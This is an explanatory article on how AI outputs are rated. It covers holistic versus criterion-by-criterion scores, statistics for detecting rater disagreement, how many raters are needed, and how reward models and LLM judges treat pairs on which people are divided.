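# Holistic scores and criterion-by-criterion rubrics: what is lost when divided judgments become one number

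## What an overall score records, and three ways judgments can be divided

AI systems write essays, summaries, code and answers to medical questions, and the people who build or buy these systems need to tell good outputs from bad ones. A program can check some outputs, such as the answer to a sum, but most others need a rater, either a person or another AI model, to judge them. The rater usually gives one score, for instance from 1 to 5, or chooses between two outputs. When several raters judge the same output, researchers commonly merge their scores into one value (the mean, the median or the majority vote), which *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) calls the pooled label. Panels can reach the same pooled label in very different ways, and a user cannot tell from the label alone how a panel reached it.

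### Who rates, and what for

Some raters are ordinary users or crowd workers. Arena, a website that ranks AI models, shows visitors two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and asks them to vote. According to its *FAQ*, Arena turns these votes into a ranking using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. The method gives each competitor a strength and assumes that a competitor of strength s beats one of strength t in s/(s + t) of votes.

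Judging specialised work requires experts and can take them a long time. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations to compare unlabelled pieces of finished work on tasks from their own occupation. Each comparison took over an hour on average. It is hard to get this much time from experts, particularly doctors, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a large language model prompted or trained to score or compare outputs. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), LLM judges made the same comparisons as clinical specialists. The LLM judges generally picked the same winner as the specialists but ranked the remaining systems differently.

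Developers use ratings to filter text as well as to rank models. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a language model scores documents from 0 to 5 for educational value and a much smaller model learns to reproduce those scores. The developer then uses the small model to choose training text from an enormous collection. Rephrasing a document in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score, so the educational-value score may partly reflect style.

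Researchers also use ratings directly in training. *RubricHub* (2026) generates several candidate answers to a question, drops those that score below a threshold and fine-tunes a model on the best one. It also uses the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which gradually shifts a model toward higher-scoring answers. A person reading a leaderboard can, in principle, go back to the votes, but a model in training receives only the score.

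### Holistic ratings, analytic ratings and preference pairs

A holistic rating gives one overall score or verdict, with the rater weighing everything at once. An analytic rating gives separate scores for named criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and safety. The distinction comes from education. *MaReS (Magdeburg Reflective Writing Scoring Rubric for Feedback)*, a scoring scheme for veterinary students' reflective essays, explains that an assessor can either rate the essay as a complete unit against a scale or break it into elements, each worth part of the mark.

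A rubric is a written list of criteria, with descriptions of what earns each score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds a finer-grained type, the atomic rubric, whose criteria are yes-or-no statements. An atomic criterion might be "names the correct dose", whereas an analytic one would be "accuracy, from 1 to 5".

A preference pair is two outputs for the same prompt and a record of which one a rater preferred. The preference is usually holistic, although a rater can also state one for each criterion. The same rater's scores and comparisons can conflict. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that when the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct acted as a judge, its scores conflicted with its direct comparisons in 23% of pairs. That count includes pairs in which the judge gave both answers the same score but still preferred one, so part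 of the conflict arises because a five-point scale is coarse.

### Four answers that average 3

Suppose six raters score four answers from 1 to 5. They give an overall score and also score two criteria, accuracy and concision.

| Answer | Accuracy, six raters | Concision, six raters | Overall, six raters | Mean overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 3 3 3 3 3 3 | 3 3 3 3 3 3 | 3 3 3 3 3 3 | 3 |
| (b) | 5 5 5 1 1 1 | 3 3 3 3 3 3 | 5 5 5 1 1 1 | 3 |
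| (c) | 5 5 5 5 5 5 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 5 5 5 1 1 1 | 3 |
| (d) | 5 5 5 5 5 5 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 3 3 3 3 3 3 | 3 |

All six raters find answer (a) middling. Three raters think answer (b) is accurate and three think it is wrong, and all six base their scores on accuracy. This is between-rater division, in which groups of raters give clearly different scores to the same item. Answer (c) produces the same two groups through weighting disagreement. All six agree that it is accurate and long-winded, but three count only accuracy and three count only concision. Answer (d) is also accurate and long-winded, but each rater is torn between the two qualities and settles on 3, which is within-rater conflict.

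An evaluator who keeps only the mean cannot tell these four cases apart. Also keeping the standard deviation of the overall scores separates (b) and (c), where it is 2, from (a) and (d), where it is zero. But it does not distinguish (b) from (c), or (d) from an answer that everyone found mediocre.

Averaged criterion scores distinguish (d) from a middling answer, because they are 5 for accuracy and 1 for concision. They are the same for (c), so they cannot show whether the raters disagreed about the verdict or each made the same compromise. They also hide the camps in (b), where accuracy averages 3, as it does in (a). Even each rater's individual criterion scores do not distinguish (c) from (d), because those two answers differ only in how the raters combined the criteria into a verdict.

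Only a record that keeps each rater's criterion scores with that rater's overall score distinguishes all four answers on its own. The spread of overall scores and the average criterion scores would together distinguish these four, but they can miss differences between other panels. Suppose six raters all give an answer 4 for accuracy and 2 for concision, but three base their overall score on accuracy and three on concision. The overall scores are 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2. In a second panel, all six raters weigh the criteria equally, but three give the answer 5 for accuracy and 3 for concision, while the other three give it 3 and 1. The overall scores and criterion averages are the same for both panels, though the first panel disagrees about weights and the second about the answer itself.

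Preference pairs record even less. If the six raters compare (c) with (a), three prefer (c) and three prefer (a). If they compare (d) with (a), nobody has a preference, but raters who must choose anyway may well produce a similar split. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, stress the difference between indifference, where raters share a tie, and disagreement, where their votes are opposed. In the Bradley-Terry model, an even split means the two items have equal strength, whether it came from indifference or disagreement.

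These losses need different remedies. In (b), the raters contradict one another on something that a source or a specialist can often settle, and if one camp is right, 3 was the wrong score. Checking facts doesn't help with (c), where someone has to decide how much concision should count, or for which readers. In (d), there is no dispute to resolve, and the remedy is to recover the diagnosis that the answer is correct but needs cutting.

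### Division and random error

Raters also differ because they get tired, misread a question or click the wrong button. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) calls noise from such temporary causes random disagreement. For a long time, researchers in language technology treated nearly all disagreement as noise. Plank (2022) disputed this in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, arguing that a question can have several plausible answers and that raters can differ for good reasons.

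The distinction matters because averaging is the right treatment for random error. If six raters are trying to report the same quality and each misses by a random amount, their mean is a better estimate than any one score, and using four times as many raters would halve its typical error. Adding raters does not reduce division in this way. If six hundred raters were split like those in (b), their mean would be a very precise 3, even though none of them gave that score.

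Asking a rater the same question twice helps separate the rater's own inconsistency from disagreement between raters. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), five human raters answered five questions a second time, which gave a separate measure of each rater's consistency. On one criterion, whether an output kept to its proper scope, the raters marked anywhere from 1 to 13 of 30 outputs as below target, and the paper attributes the gap to different readings of the rubric. Five repeated questions are thin evidence of anyone's consistency, however, and a rater who has misunderstood the instructions will misunderstand them the same way twice. Xu and colleagues class such misunderstandings as error, which better instructions or training can reduce. They think raters' written reasons help distinguish error from legitimate difference but do not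 fully settle it.

Sorting a real panel's divided judgments can be hard. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories. For each pair, they chose the better story on five criteria, including empathy and narrative complexity, and then the better story overall. They could not call a tie. On average, two readers agreed on 53.9% of judgments, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

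Carelessness does not seem to be the main explanation. The readers worked at a steady pace, and six of the seven made overall choices that followed at least one criterion fairly closely, which random clicking would not produce. The paper also cites three pairs on which all seven readers agreed. This is weaker evidence, because seven people flipping coins would all agree on about one pair in 60.

The criteria that best predicted the overall choice differed from reader to reader. Two readers relied more on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave weight to most of the criteria. The paper concludes that different weighting probably drives the low agreement, which would make the panel a case like (c). This is only partly convincing, because the raters in (c) agree on how the work does on each criterion, whereas these readers agreed on the criteria hardly more often than on the overall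 choice, from 52.1% of the time for narrative complexity to 59.2% for empathy. They seem to have disagreed about how well the stories met the criteria as well as how much each criterion mattered, and the forced choices will have added some noise.

### How to read the agreement statistics

Raw percentages mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two raters each mark 90 of 100 outputs as acceptable. If they marked at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 82% of outputs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

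kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agree on 86 outputs, kappa is 0.04/0.18, or 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Weighted kappa counts near misses on a scale as partial agreement, and Fleiss's kappa covers more than two raters.

Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it is read much like kappa. It can handle any number of raters, missing scores, and scales on which 1 and 5 are further apart than 4 and 5. The story readers' 53.9% corresponds to an alpha of 0.07. For the overall scores of the four invented answers, alpha is −0.15 when distance is measured by squared differences, even though the panel is unanimous on two of the four. A single coefficient for a whole set of items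 can therefore hide which items the raters disagree on, and He and colleagues recommend separate figures for items with high and low consensus.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings of the same items agree. It is the share of pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.6 means that the rankings agree on 80% of pairs.

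A correlation coefficient measures how consistently two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 when they do so perfectly, 0 when there is no such relation, and −1 when they move in exactly opposite directions. Pearson's coefficient uses the scores themselves, and Spearman's uses their ranks. Either can be 1 even when the scores differ. If one rater gives three answers 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect, though the raters never give an answer the same score.

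Researchers often attach words such as "moderate" or "substantial" to ranges of kappa. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that these thresholds are not generally accepted and that fixed cutoffs suit subjective tasks badly. James also warns that raters may consistently measure the wrong thing, and that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity. Agreement between overall scores also does not reveal conflict within a rater. Among the invented answers, the raters of (d) agree perfectly on the overall score even though each is conflicted.

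### The case for a single score

A single score is still useful when a decision requires ranking the options. A developer has to release one version of a model, and a filter has to keep a document or drop it. Criterion scores often don't provide a ranking. For example, an answer with 5 for accuracy and 1 for concision is neither better nor worse than one with 4 and 3 until somebody decides how much each criterion counts. Xu and colleagues argue strongly for preserving disagreement, but they accept that some settings force one decision. Their example is a court, which must issue one binding ruling but can publish the dissenting opinions beside it. Similarly, He and colleagues offer a one-number summary of how well an LLM judge matches human raters, for comparisons that require one, but want it to appear next to the detailed figures.

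The other argument for holistic scoring is that it saves time and money. *MaReS* observes that educators usually choose it for large-scale assessment because they assume it to be easy, cheap and accurate. The first two assumptions are fairly safe, since a rater has less to fill in when giving one score than when giving six. The time saved matters when raters are experts. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. At an hour or more each, that is close to 2,000 hours of professional work per model if graders make the comparisons one at a time, even without a breakdown by criterion.

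Raters can also agree more on a total than on its parts. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of scoring students' written responses, reports that human raters disagreed on most of the criteria for economics tasks but often agreed better on the summed score. An examiner who needs only an overall grade may reasonably prefer the sum. However, the sum is a calculated total, not a holistic rating, and some of the extra agreement may come from differences that cancel out. For example, a rater who gives 5 and 1 and a rater who gives 1 and 5 both give a total of 6.

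## Checking whether raters are divided before pooling their ratings

An evaluator has to check whether raters are divided before merging their scores. The evaluator keeps every score with a code for the rater who gave it, looks at the distribution of scores for each item, asks some raters to judge some items again, and tests whether the same raters side with each other across items. A split on a single item may be an accident, but raters who side together on dozens of items probably have something in common, though it may be a misreading of the instructions rather than a taste.

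Published datasets often omit the information needed for this check. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverging Preferences* that the public release of HelpSteer2, a collection of AI answers with human scores, leaves out samples on which raters disagreed strongly. In a benchmark of code summaries (short descriptions of what a piece of code does) that He and colleagues reanalysed, three people from a pool of nine scored each summary, but the released file does not record which three. If a summary received 1, 3 and 5, a reader cannot find out whether the rater who gave the 1 is harsh with everything.

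### Measuring spread and counting peaks

Variance is the usual measure of spread. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, use the standard formula for a sample of N raters:

variance = sum of (score − mean)² / (N − 1)

For the scores 1 1 1 5 5 5, the mean is 3, each squared difference is 4, and the variance is 24/5, or 4.8. (Dividing by N gives 4, the square of the standard deviation of 2 quoted earlier for this panel.)

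Variance measures how far apart the scores are but not whether they form groups. The panels 2 2 2 4 4 4 and 1 3 3 3 4 4 have the same mean, 3, and the same variance, 1.2. The first has two camps, the second one cluster and a harsh outlier. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to look at the shape of the distribution, especially whether it has one peak or several.

One way to measure how divided raters are is to calculate how much must be added to the distribution of their scores to leave it with a single peak, as a share of the new total. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) devised this measure in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* for the scores an LLM judge might give, but it works equally well for a panel of raters. Suppose shares of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 of the raters choose 1, 2 and 3. Raising the 0.2 to 0.3 removes the dip in the middle and brings the total to 1.1,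 so the measure is 0.1/1.1, or 0.09. If half the raters choose 1 and half choose 5, the shares for the three scores between them must each rise from 0 to 0.5, so the measure is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, use a related measure called nDFU (normalised distance from unimodality). To calculate it, they move outwards in both directions from the most common score, find the largest rise in the share of ratings from one score to the next, and divide that rise by the most common score's share. If three consecutive scores receive shares of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the largest rise is 0.1 and nDFU is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

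Zhang and Çöltekin propose an opposition index, which ignores peaks and looks for raters at both ends of the scale:

opposition index = 2 × (the smaller of the low share and the high share) × (1 − the middle share)

The researchers count the bottom two scores on a five-point scale as low and the top two as high. One of their examples is a comment condemning men who use derogatory words for their girlfriends. Five raters scored it 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2 on a scale from 0 (not offensive) to 2 (offensive). The low share is 0.6, the high share is 0.4 and the middle share is zero, so the index is 0.8. The researchers suggest that some raters reacted to the quoted words and others to the speaker's intent.

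These measures can rank the same panels differently:

| Scores from six raters | Variance | Added mass | nDFU | Opposition index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 5 5 5 | 4.8 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 2 2 4 4 4 | 1.2 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 3 3 5 5 5 | 1.2 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 3 3 3 4 4 | 1.2 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1 2 3 3 4 5 | 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |

The opposition index does not flag the third panel because no one gave a low score, even though half the raters found the item excellent and half found it middling. Both peak measures are zero for the last panel, whose scores cover the whole scale. With six raters and a few dozen items, the best method is to print the scores and read them. For thousands of items, an evaluator can use variance to find the widest spreads and a peak measure to sort them. Neither peak measure helps with preference pairs when raters cannot declare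 a tie, because a distribution with only two bars has no middle where it could dip. For those pairs, an evaluator can use the share of votes for the less popular answer.

Two older statistics are poor choices for small panels. The bimodality coefficient, in its simplest form, is the squared skewness (lopsidedness) plus 1, divided by the kurtosis (how heavy the tails are). Users commonly take a value above 5/9, the value for a flat distribution, as a sign of two peaks. But the coefficient equals 1, its maximum, whenever a panel uses only two different scores. Five raters who give 4 and one who gives 3 therefore get the same value as a panel split between 1 and 5. The dip test measures the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the closest single-peaked one. Its result doesn't depend on the distance between scores, so 3 3 3 4 4 4 and 1 1 1 5 5 5 produce the same result.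 Zhang and Çöltekin reject the bimodality coefficient and tests based on mixture models for panels of about five, arguing that these methods assume continuous data and large samples. The same objection applies to the dip test.

### How many raters are enough

Three raters are too few to detect division reliably. Suppose people are evenly split on a question and an evaluator picks raters at random. The second rater has a 50% chance of agreeing with the first, and so does the third, so all three agree a quarter of the time. Five raters are unanimous one time in sixteen. In general, n raters are unanimous with probability (1/2)^(n − 1).

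Uneven splits are harder to see. The table covers the case where a fifth of all possible raters hold the minority view. Its last column requires at least two raters from the minority, because a lone dissenter might have clicked the wrong button.

| Raters | Unanimous on a 50–50 question | Unanimous on an 80–20 question | At least two from the 20% camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 52% | 10% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% | 26% |
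| 10 | 0.2% | 11% | 62% |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 1% | 93% |

Small panels also produce false alarms. If three raters hold the same view but each picks the wrong answer 10% of the time, they will disagree on 27% of pairs. Three raters can only split two against one, so these disagreements look the same as those on a question that truly divides people. With six raters, the two situations are easier to tell apart. Mistakes at the same rate produce a three–three split on 1.5% of pairs, while an evenly divided population produces one 31% of the time.

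Published estimates of how many raters are needed vary with the purpose. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos find that 20 raters per comment are typically enough to attribute a split to a group such as men or women, but many datasets have three to five. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines which mix of items and raters makes statistical tests reliable. When the analysis allowed for each rater's habits across items, the best number of raters per item for one error measure rose from 40 to 100 on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for AI conversations, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. Few projects can pay for that many raters on every item. A cheaper plan is to start with five or six and recruit more for items where the first scores are far apart, although this will miss some divided items on which the first raters happened to agree.

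### Separating slips from settled views

Having raters judge the same pairs twice shows how much disagreement their own inconsistency would produce. Suppose each rater slips with probability e when choosing between two answers. A rater's two judgments of the same pair will conflict if exactly one is a slip, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e), or 18% for e = 0.1. Two raters with identical views and this slip rate would also conflict 18% of the time. If raters contradict themselves on 18% of repeated pairs but contradict one another on 40%, more than half of the disagreement between them needs another explanation.

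For scores, half the average squared difference between a rater's first and second scores likewise estimates the variance due to error. If half the repeated scores move by one point and the rest stay the same, that variance is 0.25, far below the variance of 1.2 in a panel with scores of 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4. Raters who remember their first answers will seem more consistent than they are, so some time should pass between the two rounds.

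Raters can seem divided when they differ mainly over when to call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of AI answers. In 63% of the disagreements among the five raters the study kept, one rater called a tie and the other chose a winner. When both chose a winner, they agreed well, with kappas from 0.59 to 0.83. Clearer instructions about ties might have removed much of this disagreement.

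The study left out the sixth rater, whose agreement with the others was 0.49, only slightly below the 0.56 among the other five. Excluding a rater for low agreement is risky because a careless rater and the only member of a minority camp both agree less with the majority. Asking raters some of the same questions twice would help to distinguish the two.

How raters read the answers can also help explain a split. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two answers before choosing between them. Raters who went back and forth between the answers at least twice disagreed with others more often, and the paper interprets this switching as a sign of indecision. Rereading, by contrast, was more common among raters who agreed. When raters who hesitated are split, it is more likely that they were torn or found the answers nearly equal than that they formed two firm camps. But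 the link is only statistical, and someone with firm views may also go back and forth to compare the answers carefully.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends correcting careless mistakes and unclear guidelines, but recording and analysing disagreements that come from raters' own beliefs and experience.

### Do the same people side together?

If slips or passing moods cause the splits, the members of each camp will change from item to item. Suppose six raters split three against three on 20 items. Each rater shares a side with two of the other five, so by chance any two raters should be on the same side for 40% of the items, or 8 of the 20. A given pair would be on the same side for 16 or more items about three times in 10,000. Six raters form 15 pairs, so about one panel in 200 would contain such a pair by chance.

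For larger panels, researchers use factor analysis to group the raters, though the method is usually used to group tests that measure similar abilities. They correlate every rater's scores with every other rater's and look for groups of raters whose scores rise and fall together more than the panel's general agreement would explain.

*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) is the classic study of this kind, conducted at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. The researchers asked 53 distinguished readers to grade 300 papers by first-year college students on a nine-point scale. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers left the grading uncontrolled to find out what educated people disagreed about.

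Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and none received fewer than five. However, the number of different grades grows with the size of the panel, and with 53 readers, one unusual reader can add a grade. The median correlation between pairs of readers, 0.31, is a fairer summary. It is low, but the readers still agreed substantially about which papers were better.

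The factor analysis found five "schools of thought", which accounted for most of the systematic differences in standards. Later accounts describe the schools by what their members valued most: ideas, form, flavour, mechanics or wording. The readers seem to have disagreed about how much weight to give each of these qualities. Profession explained little of the division, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

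However, the schools explained only part of the variation in grades. More than half came from random error or individual readers' preferences. An evaluator who assigned every reader to a school and attributed all the remaining differences to that school's view would be badly wrong.

Averaging a panel like this would produce a stable score and hide the schools completely. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if two readers typically correlate at r, the averages of two panels of n such readers should correlate at nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.31, that correlation is 0.57 for panels of three and 0.96 for panels of 53. A second panel of 53 drawn from the same mix of people would therefore give very similar average grades, but those averages would still depend on how many readers from each school the panel contained.

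A small sample of essays can easily suggest schools of readers that may not exist. In an earlier ETS study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) applied the same method to 20 readers and 38 essays. They found considerable general agreement and three weak groups, but warned that the groups might be due to chance. Their warning was justified because, with 38 essays, two readers whose grades were unrelated would still show a correlation beyond ±0.32 about one time in 20, and 20 readers form 190 pairs. With the later study's 300 papers, the limit is about ±0.11.

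An evaluator who knows traits of the raters, such as age or gender, can test whether those traits explain a split. In a simulated example by Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, a comment has an nDFU of 0.62 across all raters but only 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men. Dividing any panel into smaller groups can reduce nDFU by chance, so their test compares the real groups with random groups of the same sizes. In four datasets on toxicity, hate speech and the safety of AI replies, gender and race consistently explained some of the division. Personal background is likely to matter on these subjects, and the result may not carry over to judging whether a summary is clear.

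The test has to treat each item separately before combining the results. Suppose women rate one comment 5 and another 1, while men do the reverse. If the evaluator pools the two comments, each group's ratings are half 5s and half 1s, and the disagreement no longer shows.

In two datasets with five or six raters per comment, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos examined every group of at least three raters and found that for some comments every group was divided. For example, if the scores are 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, any three of them leave a gap. The researchers suspect that such panels contain too few members of a group that would explain the split. In the two DICES datasets, which have 70 or more raters per item, they always found an undivided group. This result is less informative than it seems, because among any 11 raters using a five-point scale, at least three must give the same score.

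### What divides people who compare AI answers

Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement among raters in two datasets of the kind developers use to train reward models. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs, each judged by four people from a pool of 189. Raters chose the answer they preferred or called a tie, and said whether any preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs when the excluded samples are restored. Three to five people scored each answer separately for overall helpfulness, from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived preferences from the differences in score. A one-point gap counted as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

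A pair counted as divergent if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless they all reported only ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divergent.

These rates alone cannot show that people want different things. If four raters all hold the same view and each picks the wrong answer 10% of the time, they will disagree on 34% of pairs. In a stricter subset of pairs, some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. These disagreements are harder to dismiss as hesitation over near-ties, and they make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

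The researchers then drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 divergent pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers independently labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset to test how well they agreed. Disagreement over a pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
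| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53. In a HelpSteer2 example, the user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One answer describes the server in the first person, and the other displays a command prompt as the server would. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

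The errors in the last row are faults in the AI answers, including invented facts. One rater may notice a fault that another misses, or both may notice it and disagree about how much it matters. Only the first is a rater's mistake, so even the 24% for HelpSteer2 does not measure carelessness.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most divergence reflects individual preferences rather than rater error. The table supports this, but its percentages are less certain than they look. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers, and they agreed only moderately on how to label them, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Answers often differ in length even when raters agree about them, so a difference in length does not prove that length caused the disagreement. With samples of 50 or 100 pairs, a figure such as 24% could easily be off by ten points.

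### How reward models and LLM judges treat divided pairs

A reward model scores each answer, and the gap between two scores indicates how strongly the model favours one answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that this gap should be small when people are divided. They trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. For a model trained on pooled labels to predict HelpSteer2 scores, the average gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called a tie. The gap was 1.22 for divergent pairs and 1.34 for pairs with significant preferences on both sides, so the model treated strongly divided pairs more like clear wins than like ties. Training on every individual rating instead of the pooled labels did not solve the problem.

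LLM judges also often named a winner when people disagreed. With a widely used comparison prompt, an LLM judge named a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs on which people agreed and in 73.8% of the divergent ones. In HelpSteer2 the figures were 64.6% and 57.3%, though the judge still named a winner in 65.0% of the strongly divided pairs. When people disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer whose model refuses doubtful requests by policy would lose points for refusing even where human raters disagreed about whether it should.

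To detect divided pairs, the researchers built distributional reward models. For each answer, their main version predicts a mean and a variance, which describe the range of rewards that different people might give. A difference between two answers' rewards of less than 0.5 corresponds to a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 to a slight preference, and anything larger to a significant preference. During training, the model learns to match the proportions in which raters chose these labels. It treats a pair as likely to be divided when this quantity is low:

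|mean A − mean B| − λ × (standard deviation A + standard deviation B)

The researchers tune the constant λ on separate data. A pair looks divided if the means are close or if the predicted opinions of either answer vary widely.

The measure of success was AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen strongly divided pair receives a higher division score than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agree. On MultiPref, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pooled labels reached 0.458, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the distributional model reached 0.615. On HelpSteer2, the distributional model reached 0.582, and a version that predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648. The best results were about 0.16 above those of standard models on both datasets. The main version also predicted individual raters' preferences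 as accurately as the ordinary model did.

An AUROC of 0.648 still means that the model ranks a divided pair below an agreed one about a third of the time. The model can help an evaluator choose which items to send to more raters, but it cannot replace the extra raters. Zhang and Çöltekin had similar trouble predicting disagreement from the text of offensive, hateful and toxic comments. Their models' predicted variances correlated with the actual variances at roughly 0.3 to 0.45, and the models often underestimated the opposition index on the most divided items.

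The WildBench benchmark uses an LLM judge to score answers to real users' requests. Zhang and colleagues used their model to find its 50 most divisive prompts, the top 5%. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always favoured compliance. In another six, a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and that answer lost five times. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from general tests of capability. This makes the ranking fairer to cautious models, but the benchmark then no longer measures how models handle contested requests. Reporting results on these prompts separately would avoid both problems.

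### When selecting for disagreement misleads

He and colleagues examined three benchmarks software researchers use to test LLM judges. The first contains 1,163 summaries of Java and Python code, each scored by three people for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency. The second has 400 commit messages, the notes programmers write to explain a change to a program. Six volunteers scored how well each message described what had changed and why. In the third, nine computer science students scored the readability of 124 pieces of Java code.

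The researchers sorted the items by how closely the raters agreed:

| Benchmark | High consensus | Partial consensus | Low consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries, three criteria | 30–64% | 33–60% | 3–12% |
| Commit messages, "what" | 8.5% | 46.5% | 45% |
| Commit messages, "why" | 21% | 29% | 50% |
| Code readability | 48% | 45% | 7% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the researchers had to adapt the definitions of consensus to the size of the panel. A code summary has low consensus only if all three scores differ, so 1 1 5 counts as partial. A commit message has low consensus if its highest and lowest scores are at least two points apart, so 2 2 2 2 2 4 counts as low. Some of the difference between 12% for code summaries and 50% for commit messages therefore comes from the rule and the number of raters, and it doesn't show that commit messages are four times as controversial.

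He and colleagues then asked whether LLM judges do better than people on contested items, as earlier comparisons had seemed to show. The usual comparison is unfair to the people because it checks the LLM judge's scores against the panel's median, which smooths out individual errors, but checks each person's scores against those of other individuals. The researchers therefore compared each person's scores with the median of the other raters' scores.

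This changed the result for explanations of why a commit was made. Over all 400 messages, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.75 with the pooled label, higher than the human raters' 0.69 with one another but lower than a held-out human's 0.78. On the low-consensus messages, GPT-4 reached 0.63, compared with 0.40 among the human raters and 0.57 for a held-out human. Its lead over the held-out human was not statistically significant.

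A second distortion remains after this correction, because the researchers chose the contested items using the same human scores that they then compared. Suppose the right score for every item is 3, and raters A, B and C each give 2, 3 or 4 at random with equal probability. If we keep only the items on which one of A and B gave 2 and the other gave 4, A and B always differ by two points, but C is on average only two-thirds of a point from their midpoint. C looks like a much better judge, although all three are equally good, because only A's and B's errors affected which items were kept.

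The researchers tested for this by putting a human in the LLM judge's place. On contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo had beaten the human baseline for content adequacy by 0.43 in both Java and Python. They treated one human rater as the judge and selected summaries using the disagreement between the other two. That rater led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. GPT-4-turbo's original advantage is therefore not evidence that it judges better than a person.

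With six raters, the researchers could use a cleaner method, in which three raters' scores determined which commit messages were contested and the other three provided the human comparison. GPT-4's lead on explanations of why a change was made fell to 0.03. The three newer models tested, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on the original judges, and neither did two systems that used several AI agents or judging strategies to produce a score.

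The same distortion arises when an evaluator looks for division by picking the items with the widest spread of ratings. Some of these items truly divide people, while on others a few raters happened to err in opposite directions. Asking new raters about the selected items helps to tell the two apart, because random errors will mostly not recur on the same items. If the new panel splits as the old one did, that is much better evidence of a real division.

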